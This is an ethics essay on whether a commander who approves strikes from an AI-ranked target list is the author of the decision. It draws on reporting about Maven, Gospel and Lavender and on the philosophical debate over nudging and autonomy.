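# Whether machine-framed choices leave a commander the author of a lethal decision

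## How a machine-built target list reaches a commander

Armed forces have used computers to help find targets for decades. Since the late 2010s, many of these programs have relied on machine learning, which extracts statistical patterns from large stores of data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A targeting aid is software that finds, ranks or labels possible targets for a human who decides on the strike. Each possible target put forward for that decision is called a nomination. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it.

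People disagree about whether a commander who picks from a machine-built list is the author of the decision. The decision may be the commander's own, with reasons the commander can answer for, or the commander may only ratify it, formally approving a choice whose substance was already fixed elsewhere.

In an invented case, a targeting aid tracks 3,000 objects in one district, including trucks, houses and radio masts. Twelve appear on the commander's screen as ranked nominations, each with a label, such as "rocket launcher" or "command post", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The commander approves three and rejects nine. Nobody forces those choices, but the commander has no part in leaving out the other 2,988 objects. No commander could study 3,000 objects in a morning, so something has to narrow them down. Whether the commander is the author of the decision depends on how much is left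 to decide after that.

### From sensor data to approval

Military doctrines divide targeting in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several of them into a four-phase cycle. Commanders set goals, staffs identify targets and draw up lists, forces attack, and analysts assess the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back. The list in the example belongs to the second phase. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes how software can help detect, validate, nominate and prioritize targets in this phase. It cites an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of all targeting work. Most of the work therefore happens before targets reach the commander, with or without machine learning. A targeting aid adds design decisions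 to this earlier work, and at least five of them shape what the commander sees.

The earliest concerns data. If drones fly mainly over the north of the district, the nominations will cluster there, and the twelve entries won't show whether the south is quiet or just unwatched. Stored records also go out of date. On the first day of the US war with Iran in 2026, a cruise missile struck an elementary school in the town of Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites the UN and Iranian officials as saying that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. The building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A record from before the wall would still place the school on a military base. The date of an entry can therefore matter a great deal, whether or not such a record,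 or any software, led to this strike.

The software gives each object a probability of being a military target, and someone must then choose the threshold above which an object counts as a candidate. Suppose that 60 of the 3,000 objects really are military targets. At a low threshold, the software flags 90 percent of those 60 and 5 percent of the other 2,940. That makes 54 correct flags and 147 wrong ones, so only about 27 percent of the flagged objects are military targets. At a higher threshold, the software might flag 60 percent of the real targets and 0.5 percent of the rest, which gives 36 correct flags and about 15 wrong ones. A much larger share of the flags is then correct, but the list omits 18 real targets that the low threshold caught. Choosing between the two settings means weighing missed enemies against endangered civilians, and an engineer may make that choice long before the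 commander sees the list. Blanchard and Bruun point out that targeting aids can require decisions about target types as early as the design stage.

The 51 remaining candidates then need an order. One simple method is a weighted sum:

priority = *a* × military value + *b* × urgency − *c* × expected civilian harm

Every quantity runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the list includes a rocket launcher in an orchard (value 0.6, urgency 0.5, civilian harm 0.1) and a command post in an apartment block (0.9, 0.6, 0.7). With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the command post ranks higher, at 0.49 to the launcher's 0.43. If *c*, the weight on civilian harm, rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the launcher scores 0.41 and the command post 0.35. If twelfth place falls at about 0.40, the command post no longer appears on the screen. Many people would welcome that result, but it means that whether the command post is worth the lives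 of the people upstairs was decided without the commander.

Besides ranking objects, the program gives each one a label and a confidence score. The same image can support the label "rocket launcher" or "truck with long load", and a commander may ask different questions depending on which one appears. If engineers have checked the scores against known cases, a score of 0.87 can mean that 87 of every hundred past objects with that score matched their label. Otherwise it is just an internal number of the program, though it looks the same on the screen. Either way, the score doesn't measure how confident anyone should be that a strike is lawful or wise.

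Last, the cut-off may be set at twelve nominations because that is how many fit on the display. The thirteenth candidate could trail the twelfth by a hundredth of a point, but the commander doesn't see it or the 38 others left off the list.

Together these decisions make up the choice architecture, which is the way options are selected, ordered, labeled and presented to the person who chooses. It consists of curation, the choice of which items reach the decision-maker, and framing, the order, labels, scores and wording with which those items appear. The data, threshold and cut-off are part of curation, while the labels and scores are part of framing. The ranking weights are part of both, because a candidate's position on the list affects how much attention it gets and determines whether it falls below the cut-off.

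A commander can partly resist framing by ignoring the scores, starting from the bottom of the list or asking for the raw footage. Even so, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the way a recommendation is presented may predispose people to accept it, even when the whole decision formally rests with them. The commander can do less about curation, because it is hard to ask about an object one has never heard of.

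*Who Holds the Reins?*, a Stanford FSI essay in the Stanford International Policy Review, argues from this that a system controlling the number and variety of options can steer people toward choices they would not have made independently, often without their noticing. It concludes that people who lose control over the choice architecture also lose control over the reasoning, so the decision is no longer their own. The claim about steering is plausible, but it does not seem to establish a complete loss of reasoning, because the commander in the example turned down nine nominations, presumably for reasons. Taken literally, the argument would also deny authorship to any commander who works from a briefing by human staff.

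### Reports on Maven, Gospel and Lavender

Public knowledge of real targeting aids is patchy. Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to September 2024 but could not independently verify the accounts, and they caution against definite statements about what each system did at which stage. It therefore helps to note the source of each claim.

The best-documented system is the American Maven Smart System, a Palantir interface that combines satellite images, drone video, infrared sensor data and other sources. It now uses the output of Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in April 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video. The department had more than 4 million hours of this video by 2019. According to press descriptions that Nadibaidze and colleagues collect, yellow boxes on the system's map mark potential targets and blue boxes mark no-strike zones. Schuyler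 Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that US forces relied on Maven for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Moore added that the system only helped to find potential targets and that humans double-checked its recommendations.

The war with Iran was on a much larger scale. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Brennan describes Maven as central to identifying and prioritizing targets, with Anthropic's language model Claude as an additional reasoning layer. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI had helped to cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't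 measure the time spent on each decision, since many officers work in parallel and staffs prepare some targets long in advance. It is less certain how many of the strikes began as machine nominations. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, Maven was behind almost all of 13,500 strikes, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.

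The software's design also determines what counts as success. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that forces deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. In his view, the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory any closer. A commander who sees twelve nominations on the screen is prompted to ask which of them to strike, but not whether striking helps.

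Evidence on civilian harm comes from an earlier, smaller US campaign in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi (2026) examined the strikes there in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the version in The Intercept, gives the counts. Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52, though a good part of the rise in total deaths reflects the larger number of strikes. Looser rules for strikes could also explain the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes had previously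 had to meet a standard of near certainty. The figures do not support the claim that Maven reduced harm, but they cannot show that it caused the increase.

Shabibi also describes a strike that is closer to the example. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, most US surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, told NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. If the account is right, the commander made the decision to attack, but would not have considered the vehicle without the software.

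Israel's systems are more heavily disputed. The Israeli military acknowledges using AI tools to identify targets in Gaza, and by its own figures it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Most of the detail comes from +972 Magazine and Local Call, two outlets that interviewed Israeli intelligence sources. They describe a system called Gospel that marks buildings and another called Lavender that marks people. Lavender reportedly gave each of Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Wood and colleagues list phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of residence among the inputs. The Guardian reported in a headline in April 2024 that 37,000 people had been identified as targets.

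The reports on how people used Lavender's output bear most directly on authorship. According to the +972 sources, intelligence staff checked samples of the list by hand for the first two weeks. They stopped when a sample came out 90 percent accurate, and from then on treated the list almost as an order. Reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person at first, mostly to make sure that the person was male. If the 90 percent held for all 37,000 people listed, about 3,700 were listed wrongly. That estimate is very uncertain, because a sample from the first weeks may not represent later entries and the accuracy figure depends on what the checkers counted as correct. What reviewers checked matters more than the estimate, because confirming that someone is male does not show that he is a fighter, which is the only thing that could justify the strike.

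The Israeli military rejects this account. In a June 2024 statement, it called Gospel and Lavender "merely tools" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that human analysts always identify the targets. Wood and colleagues note that Israel also says a human must approve every lethal action, and that it has likened its system to a glorified Excel sheet. Both accounts could be accurate, since the statement describes a procedure and the sources describe what people did under pressure. Some analysts cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues likewise suggest that Lavender was meant to store intelligence, but that users may have treated it as a way to validate targets.

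### Why "meaningful human control" now covers decision support

Officials in both countries answer criticism by pointing to the human who approves. Many people doubted that such an answer was enough, so the phrase "meaningful human control" came into use for the standard that human involvement in the use of force must be substantive and not only formal. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, traces the phrase to the debate over autonomous weapons, whose critics feared that nobody would be responsible for the deaths. The usual reply was to keep a human "in the loop", but the word "meaningful" was added because a human who supervises a machine working far faster than people can may have no real effect on it. Philosophers have since turned the phrase into two conditions, tracking and tracing. Targeting aids at first seemed to lie outside the debate, since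 they are designed to leave the decision to a human. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, disagree, arguing from the reported Israeli practice that such systems now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and so could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. Blanchard and Bruun see a similar risk, that the human becomes a passive approver, and they add that the line between weapon and aid depends partly on settings. The Patriot air defense system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. An operator who approves everything in manual mode gets much the same results as the automatic mode. In September 2026 witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough for control, as Oliverio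 (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### What authorship would require

People who argue about targeting aids often switch between different meanings of "responsible." Kozlovski, drawing on the philosophers Gary Watson and David Shoemaker, distinguishes three of these meanings.

Attributability concerns whose values a decision expresses. Suppose the command post in the apartment block appears on the screen, and the commander turns it down because the gain is not worth the deaths of the families upstairs. That refusal reveals something about the commander's values. If the ranking weights had already removed the command post, the commander would have had nothing to refuse, and the value judgment would lie in weights that somebody else chose. Zeiser (2024) argues in *Owning Decisions* that decision-support tools generally make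 it hard to attribute the value judgments in a decision to any human.

Answerability concerns who can explain and justify the decision. If an investigator asks why the commander approved the strike on the launcher, a commander who says "It had fired an hour earlier, and I watched the footage" has answered the question. One who says "It was ranked fourth, at 0.91" has only repeated the software's output.

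Accountability concerns whether blame or punishment is fair, which depends on what the person knew and could control. If the supposed launcher turns out to have been a farm truck loaded with irrigation pipe, it is fair to blame a commander who skipped footage that was one click away, and much less fair to blame one who had no way to check the label.

Kozlovski describes Herbert, a hiring manager who rejects an applicant on the advice of accredited software. The software is biased against Black women, though Herbert has good reason to believe it is not. He does not know that he is discriminating, cannot explain the recommendation, and holds no discriminatory values, so on Kozlovski's analysis he is not directly responsible for the discrimination in any of the three senses. It is debatable how far this applies to a commander. The law of war obliges attackers to take precautions, so trusting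 an approved tool is a weaker excuse for a commander than for a hiring manager. Commanders can also sometimes look at the target themselves, whereas Herbert cannot look inside the software, but this advantage mostly disappears when they have 20 seconds per target.

Authorship combines attributability and answerability. Accountability is a further matter, because military law can hold commanders to account for acts of subordinates that they did not choose. A finding that the commander is liable therefore does not show that the commander was the author. Four conditions are candidates for what would show it:

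1. The decision responds to the commander's reasons. Had there been children next to the launcher, the commander would have noticed and refused.
2. The options are adequate. The twelve nominations contain real alternatives, and waiting or striking nothing remains open.
3. The influence is not manipulative. Order, labels and scores inform the commander's judgment and do not work by getting around it.
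4. The commander understands what is being decided. That includes knowing that 0.87 refers to the label and not to the lawfulness of the strike, and that 39 more candidates lie below the cut-off.

A decision can meet some of these conditions and not others. A commander may understand every setting and still face twelve poor options, and an excellent list may reach someone who approves whatever is at the top. It is unclear whether authorship needs all four conditions, or how fully a decision must meet each. Under very strict versions, hardly any commander, past or present, would be the author of a strike, while very loose versions would count the reviewer who checked only that the target was male.

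## Whether nudges bypass reason

The software shows the commander all twelve nominations, but the order it puts them in may affect which ones the commander approves. Philosophers have argued about this kind of influence since 2008, when the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published *Nudge*, a book on how small changes in presentation can help people eat better and save more. Critics object that such changes work by bypassing people's reasoning. If they are right, and the same holds for a target list, an approval that results partly from the order of the list is to that extent not the commander's own.

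### What counts as a nudge

Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of the choice architecture that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or changing economic incentives much. In one standard example from Schmidt and Engelen's *The ethics of nudging* (2020), a cafeteria puts apples at eye level, and diners take more of them. In another, a country registers everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out, and more people stay on the register.

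Suppose a general wants the commander to approve a strike on the rocket launcher in the orchard. Threatening to relieve the commander of duty would be coercion, and promising a promotion would be an incentive. Showing footage of the launcher firing would be providing information, and explaining why the footage makes the strike urgent would be an argument. Moving the launcher from fourth to first on the list would be a nudge. The commander would have the same options, career prospects and evidence as before, but would probably be more likely to approve.

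The line between nudges and information is disputed. Thaler and Sunstein count some educational campaigns as nudges, whereas Schmidt and Engelen exclude plain information, partly because it doesn't raise critics' worries about nudging. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, offers a more exact test based on heuristics, rules of thumb that use only a few of the available considerations. One heuristic is to do nothing when you know too little to make an informed choice. On Parmer's account, a feature of a situation is a nudge if it lets someone follow a heuristic they are disposed to use. A default option is a nudge because it lets people follow the heuristic of doing nothing. People are nudged once the disposition is triggered, for instance when they conclude that they know too little, but they may still choose something else.

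Thaler and Sunstein's definition doesn't cover everything a targeting aid does. The commander can't approve an object that never reaches the screen, so omitting it is not a nudge. If one click opened the full list, omitting it would be more like a nudge. The debate about nudging therefore applies mainly to framing and much less to curation.

### The bypassing argument

The case against nudges has two premises and a conclusion:

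1. A choice is autonomous to the extent that it comes from the chooser's own evaluation and deliberation.
2. Nudges work, at least in part, through processes that are not deliberation.
3. A nudged choice therefore reflects the tactics of the choice architect as well as the chooser's judgment, and is less autonomous for that reason.

An influential version comes from the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010), quoted at length in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018). They accept that nudges hardly affect freedom, meaning the alternatives people can choose, but they worry about people's control over their own evaluations. They imagine a government that makes television stations flash the subliminal message "Brush your teeth!" during popular programs, and assume it works. A seat belt law restricts drivers more, but a driver who buckles up knows about the law and decides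 to obey it. The viewers keep all their options but don't know why they are brushing more often. Hausman and Welch think the message may be the greater threat.

The bypassing argument is about how a commander comes to approve a strike. Officials who defend targeting aids often stress that the commander is free to refuse, but this only addresses the concern that the commander lacks options.

Hausman and Welch acknowledge that framing and inertia affect many choices even when nobody has designed them to, so a nudged choice may be no less the person's own. (Whether anyone could present a target list neutrally is a separate dispute.) They add that some nudges, such as cooling-off periods, counteract a weakness without pushing people toward either option. They also admit that a soft smile or an air of authority may persuade people more than a sound argument does, but they still see a large difference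 between trying to convince someone with facts and trying to take advantage of their inattention.

Their conclusion is also a matter of degree. They write that a nudged action does not reflect "exclusively" the person's own evaluation, so the action could still largely reflect that evaluation. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that a commander who approves the top entry is only ratifying it.

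### Whether a nudge gives a reason

Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, rejects the premise that nudges bypass reasoning. Ballot order is one of the hardest cases for his view because its effect looks so clearly irrational. Candidates at the top of a ballot get slightly more votes, and in Australia an estimated 0.7 percent of voters simply number the candidates from top to bottom. Levy suggests that people generally take prominence as an implicit recommendation, and it is often sensible to follow recommendations. The effect is strongest among voters who know little about the candidates, as one would expect if people rely on position when they lack better information.

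A medical experiment by Aberegg, Haponik and Terry comes closer to targeting. They described a patient to lung specialists and asked whether they would order a CT scan, and 54 percent said yes. Other specialists read that a colleague had already ordered the scan but that nobody had performed it yet, and 71 percent let it go ahead rather than cancel it. The experimenters saw this as a bias, because the patient's symptoms were the same in both versions. Levy disagrees, since another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

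Levy adds that people who are tired or overloaded are right to give more weight to recommendations, because their own judgment is temporarily worse. By that reasoning, the reviewers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each Lavender entry had more reason to rely on the list than reviewers with an hour would have had. But relying on the list makes sense only if the list is good. Levy accepts this point in general terms, writing that a badly chosen default gives people bad reasons and impairs their autonomy much as a lie does. On this view, whether a layout impairs autonomy depends on whether the reason it suggests is a good one.

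Parmer is sympathetic to Levy's argument but thinks it is incomplete. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy would say that a reasoning mechanism has misfired, but we can't tell a misfire from normal operation if we know only that the mechanism is fast and mostly unconscious.

Douglas raises a further objection in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*. In Douglas's example, a person who sees a receipt on the pavement always assumes that a stranger dropped it to recommend the shop. Even when a stranger really has done so, Douglas argues, this person perceives a recommendation without recognizing one, because they would have seen one even if nobody had made it. Diners who reach for food at eye level may be in the same position. In a field experiment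 at a train station, Kroese and colleagues found that only 3 of 91 customers could afterwards identify the nudge, and that it worked equally well whether or not the experimenters disclosed its purpose. This is indirect evidence against Levy, though customers may have taken the display for advice all along. The evidence on defaults is more favorable to Levy. McKenzie and colleagues found that people who had been given a default were more likely to explain their choice as "what the experimenters wanted".

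### Rational processes and the thirst drug

Andreas Schmidt defends nudges without claiming that they give reasons. As Douglas reconstructs the argument, Schmidt separates the complaint that nudges exploit irrational processes from the complaint that they make people less rational than they would otherwise have been. Schmidt's answer to both relies on an ecological view of rationality, which holds that a way of deciding is rational if it reliably serves a person's ends in the kind of environment where they use it, given how their mind works. It can be quick and unconscious, and can ignore relevant information. Taking whatever is at eye level is a poor rule in a shop that puts its most profitable sweets there, but a good one in a cafeteria that puts healthy food there for diners who want to be healthy. A nudge can therefore make people more rational by improving the match between them and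 their surroundings.

"Start at the top" may be a perfectly rational rule for a commander, so long as the machine's ranking reflects what the commander is trying to achieve. But the rule can stop being rational without any visible change. Suppose engineers tuned the ranking for open country, and the army then uses it in a city where fighters and families share buildings. The screen looks the same and the commander reasons the same way, but the rule no longer reliably serves the commander's ends.

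Douglas argues that such defenses may prove too much. In a cool prison cafeteria, the prisoners drink too little water, so the staff spray a hormone into the air that makes people thirsty. They tell the prisoners about it, but there is nowhere else to eat. Some prisoners take a cup of water they would otherwise have left. Spraying the hormone is a nonconsensual neurointervention, meaning it changes the state of someone's brain without their consent and by a route other than perception.

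Thirst normally serves people's ends, so the drug doesn't exploit an irrational process. It also brings the prisoners' responses closer to what they need, so on Schmidt's view it makes them more rational. The drug might even count as giving a reason. The staff use it because the prisoners have reason to drink, and if we suppose that it works more strongly on those who are more dehydrated, their response tracks their actual reason to drink. Yet most people would deny that drugging prisoners, secretly or openly, treats them as rational agents. Defenders of nudges must either find a relevant difference between the drug and the nudge or accept that some such drugging does treat people as rational, and Douglas leaves both options open.

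The example casts doubt on whether a sound process and a good result are enough, though it doesn't show that nudges are disrespectful. If a spray in a command post made officers warier the greater the real danger to civilians, their decisions might well improve. But an officer who rejected a strike and could tell an investigator only "I felt uneasy" would not have explained the decision. Answerability seems to require that the commander be able to identify the reason, not merely act in line with it.

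### Reasoning well toward someone else's ends

Parmer agrees with the defenders that people can reason well while they are being nudged. To do so, they must be using a heuristic that suits the situation and be able to drop it when there is reason to. Someone who plans to make peanut brittle will normally conclude that they should buy peanuts, but a good reasoner gives up the plan if a visitor has a severe peanut allergy. Similarly, a commander working down from the top of the list might skip an entry because families live upstairs, a reason that outweighs its high rank. Or the commander might learn that the drone footage is a day old, so the rank may no longer count for anything.

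Parmer uses this to derive three specifications for responsible nudges. The heuristic should work well in the situation, it should draw on the person's own view of what matters, and the person's contrary reasons should be able to interrupt it. Parmer knew of no direct test of whether contrary reasons actually interrupt the heuristic.

A nudge can meet all three specifications and still be objectionable. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts high-profit snacks by the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, by the cash registers. Many customers take the first snack that is good enough. This is a reasonable way to shop, and they could walk on if they wanted to. But the grocer relies on this good sense to sell them the worse snack. Parmer concludes that the grocer leaves the customers' ability to guide themselves intact and uses it to undermine their autonomy in some other respect.

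A targeting aid could work in a similar way. A commander could judge each nomination sensibly and still serve the aim Feldstein criticized, of generating as many targets as possible. It would be odd to call this a failure of reasoning. The commander might make each approval freely but have little part in deciding what the approvals were for.

Enoch argues in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* that the problem lies in how people's control over a choice is linked to their deep commitments. Suppose someone who keeps kosher resists the bacon in a cafeteria. If the owner has hidden the bacon below eye level to make this more likely, the diner still has the final say and acts in line with the commitment. But "because it was his choice, and he keeps kosher" no longer fully explains what happened. According to Enoch, autonomy suffers to the extent that the explanation has to mention the nudge, even if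 the diner reasoned very well.

Suppose our commander is committed to sparing civilians and does not approve a strike on the command post in the apartment block. If the commander looked at the building and decided against the strike, the refusal is fully the commander's own. If the post was ranked eleventh and the commander stopped reading carefully after the fifth entry, the outcome is the same but is due mostly to the ranking. Enoch's account handles such mixed cases well because it treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Its weakness is that what counts as a good explanation depends on context, so two investigators with different questions could reach different verdicts on the same approval.

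### Rank order, a red label and a checked box

Sunstein (2024) warns against judging nudges in the abstract, since a fair objection to default rules may not apply to warnings or reminders. The features of a target list are also better judged one at a time, by asking what reason the commander could take from each, whether that reason is accurate, and whether the commander can discount it.

Ranking one target above another suggests that it matters more. In the running example, the command post outranks the launcher only while civilian harm has a weight below 0.3, so the order is accurate only for someone who gives civilian harm less weight than that. The order also doesn't show how close the two scores are. A commander can always start from the bottom of the list, but correcting the order requires the separate values for military worth, urgency and civilian harm. If the screen shows only the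 total score, a commander who distrusts the order can't work out a better one.

Suppose the software shows a label in red when its confidence score is above 0.8, and in yellow otherwise. Schmidt and Engelen cite traffic-light labels on food as nudges that direct attention to something relevant and leave room for reflection. But a red food label refers to a nutrient that a laboratory can measure, whereas a red "rocket launcher" label could mean that the software is confident, that the object is dangerous, or both. Under this rule, a farm truck with a score of 0.81 would look more threatening than a real launcher at 0.79. The commander can discount the color by reading the score, if the score is reliable. The alarm that red causes may be harder to set aside. Schmidt and Engelen note that gruesome pictures on cigarette packs work through emotion, and a threat color may also do so.

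Finally, the launcher might arrive with "approve" already checked. The commander could reasonably take this as a recommendation, much as the lung specialists did with the scan. If an intelligence officer checked the box after watching the footage, the commander is right, and the check is evidence. If the software checks whatever ranks highest, the check adds no information beyond the rank. A commander who can't tell which happened is like the person with the receipts, who sees a recommendation whether or not there is one. Unchecking the box takes one click, so in a narrow sense the default is very easy to resist. But it also changes what happens when the commander is unsure. Following the rule "if you know too little, do nothing" would normally mean that nobody fires, whereas with the box checked it could mean a strike.

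The checked box seems the hardest of the three features to defend, unless a person checked it and the screen shows who did. Rank order is easier to justify, at least where the commander can see what went into it. If the rank, the color and the check all come from the same score, a commander may count that score as three separate reasons to strike.

None of this means that the layout decides most cases. Schmidt and Engelen point out that a cafeteria nudge would count as a success if it raised apple consumption by 10 percent, even though most diners would choose as they did before. In targeting, a much smaller effect would matter, even one that changed ten decisions in a thousand. It might be impossible to say which ten, because, as Enoch observes, evidence about nudges is statistical and does not show what a particular person would have done without one. An investigator may never learn whether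 the red label changed the decision to strike the launcher, but can still find out whether the commander had another reason to strike, such as having watched the launcher fire.

### Who benefits from the nudge

The usual defense of civilian nudges is that they are self-regarding, meaning that they aim to help the person choosing, as a pension default helps employees save. This requires a standard for what makes a choice better, and Thaler and Sunstein use the chooser's own preferences, "purified" of mistakes. Hausman objects in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that this standard conflicts with behavioral economics, which finds that people have no stable ranking of alternatives to purify.

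The standard would fail for a target list even if the commander's preferences were stable. Whether a strike may kill the family above the command post depends on who is in the building, what the strike would achieve, and what law and morality allow, not on what the commander prefers.

Other-regarding nudges, which aim at the good of someone other than the chooser, are also common in civilian life. Schmidt and Engelen mention road markings that make drivers safer for everyone, and opt-out rules for organ donation. But these examples mostly protect or help third parties, while a nudge toward approving a strike may get them killed. The standard safeguard is that the chooser can refuse the nudge. A commander can reject a nominated target, just as a diner can take fries instead of salad, but the potential target, who has the most to lose, can't opt out.

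This also weakens the autonomy objection when a nudge favors restraint. An army could leave every box unchecked by default, or require the commander to open the footage before the approve button works. The family in the apartment block would have little sympathy for a complaint that these measures interfere with the commander's autonomy. Enoch discusses only nudges that benefit the chooser, for the related reason that other considerations may matter more in other cases.

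A nudge can be well justified and still make a decision less the commander's own. The people at risk have reason to care about both. They would rather the commander used a list that steers him or her away from killing them by mistake, even if the decision is then less the commander's own. But if a strike does kill someone, the survivors can fairly expect the commander to answer for it.

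## Whether a target list can be presented neutrally

Critics who say that nudges bypass reasoning seem to assume that the commander could have had a list without nudges. Sunstein and Thaler (2003) deny this in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, which describes a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The food has to come in some order, so the director will affect what people eat whether or not she wants to. They call opposition to all such steering "a literal nonstarter."

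For a target list, the inevitability argument runs as follows:

1. Every list has an order, a cut-off and labels.
2. Each of these affects which targets the commander approves.
3. So no way of presenting the list is neutral.
4. So it is idle to object to framing as such, and people can only argue about which framing to use.

If this is right, a commander can't disown a strike just because the software ranked the target first, since something had to be first.

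### Three targets and one weight

Suppose a staff scores three nominations from 0 to 10 for military advantage and for risk to civilians. A is an ammunition store under an apartment building, with an advantage of 9 and a risk of 7. B is a mortar position at the edge of a field, with 6 and 2. C is a fuel depot behind a row of shops, with 8 and 5. The software ranks them by a shorter version of the earlier weighted sum, in which *w* is the weight on civilian risk:

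score = military advantage − *w* × civilian risk

| Weight *w* | A | B | C | Order on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 | A, C, B |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | C, then A and B tied |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | B, C, A |

Site A ranks first when *w* is below 0.5, C from 0.5 to about 0.67, and B above that. The rows use the same facts about the three sites and differ only in how much military advantage someone will give up to lower the risk to civilians, which is a value judgment. A commander who sees only "A, C, B" can't tell what judgment produced that ranking.

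The weight also affects which targets make the cut-off, as it did for the command post. If the screen has room for only two targets, a rule as trivial as alphabetical order breaks the tie at 0.6 and determines whether A or B appears. Leaving the weight out doesn't make the list neutral, because sorting by military advantage alone is the same as setting *w* to zero, which puts A first.

The formula is only an illustration, not the legal definition of proportionality. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It sets no fixed ratio between the two, and it applies to each attack separately, so attacking A could be unlawful even if A tops the list.

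### How much of the influence is unavoidable

The first premise is true of only some features. Something has to come first on a list, but nobody has to print labels in red or check the "approve" box in advance. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) makes a similar exception to its own claim that defaults are unavoidable. A choice architect can leave every box unchecked and require people to pick one before they continue. Illinois asks drivers renewing their licenses whether they want to be organ donors, and 60 percent sign up, compared with 38 percent nationally. A target list could likewise require the commander to mark each nomination "approve" or "reject", though the target may still escape while the commander hesitates.

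How far the second premise holds depends on the feature and on how people use the list. *The Power of Rankings* draws on a field experiment in which the travel site Expedia varied the order of its offers. The order affected which offers people looked at, but not what they bought once they had looked. Officers may choose differently from travelers, for whom a bad choice does little harm. But if commanders behave similarly, rank matters mainly because it affects which files they open. A commander who opened the files on A, B and C would then escape most of the ranking's influence. Opening every file is feasible with three nominations but much harder with fifty.

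The third step should therefore be that no presentation is *perfectly* neutral. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that language models cannot be completely neutral about politics, partly because even taking no position favors the stronger side. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they compare ways of getting closer to it. A target list with no red labels and no checked boxes is closer to neutral than one with both, even though one target must still be listed first.

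### Whether unavoidable influence excuses a particular list

The fourth step does not follow even if the first three are sound. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, compare this inference to arguing that killing is justified because everyone dies eventually. Some target has to come first, but it doesn't have to be A, and whoever chose a weight of 0.4 instead of 1 must still justify that choice to the commander.

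Thaler and Sunstein can accept this because they think some arrangements are better than others. The director in their chapter could arrange the food to make the students best off, shuffle it, copy what the children would choose on their own, favor the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, or maximize profit. They prefer the first option, and few people would dispute that children should eat more vegetables. Ranking targets is more controversial. People who disagree about civilian risk will disagree about whether A or B belongs at the top, so an instruction to use the best order leaves the decision to whoever sets *w*.

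Even a list designed purely to help the commander would misrepresent how the targets compare. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) analyzes a mathematical model in which a person is less likely to pick an item the later it appears in an algorithm's ranking. In that model, the ranking that gives the person the best chance of picking their favorite item puts it first and then lists the others from worst to second best, presumably because the second best is the one they are most likely to pick by mistake. A designer could build such a list only by knowing the right answer beforehand, in which case the commander has little left to decide.

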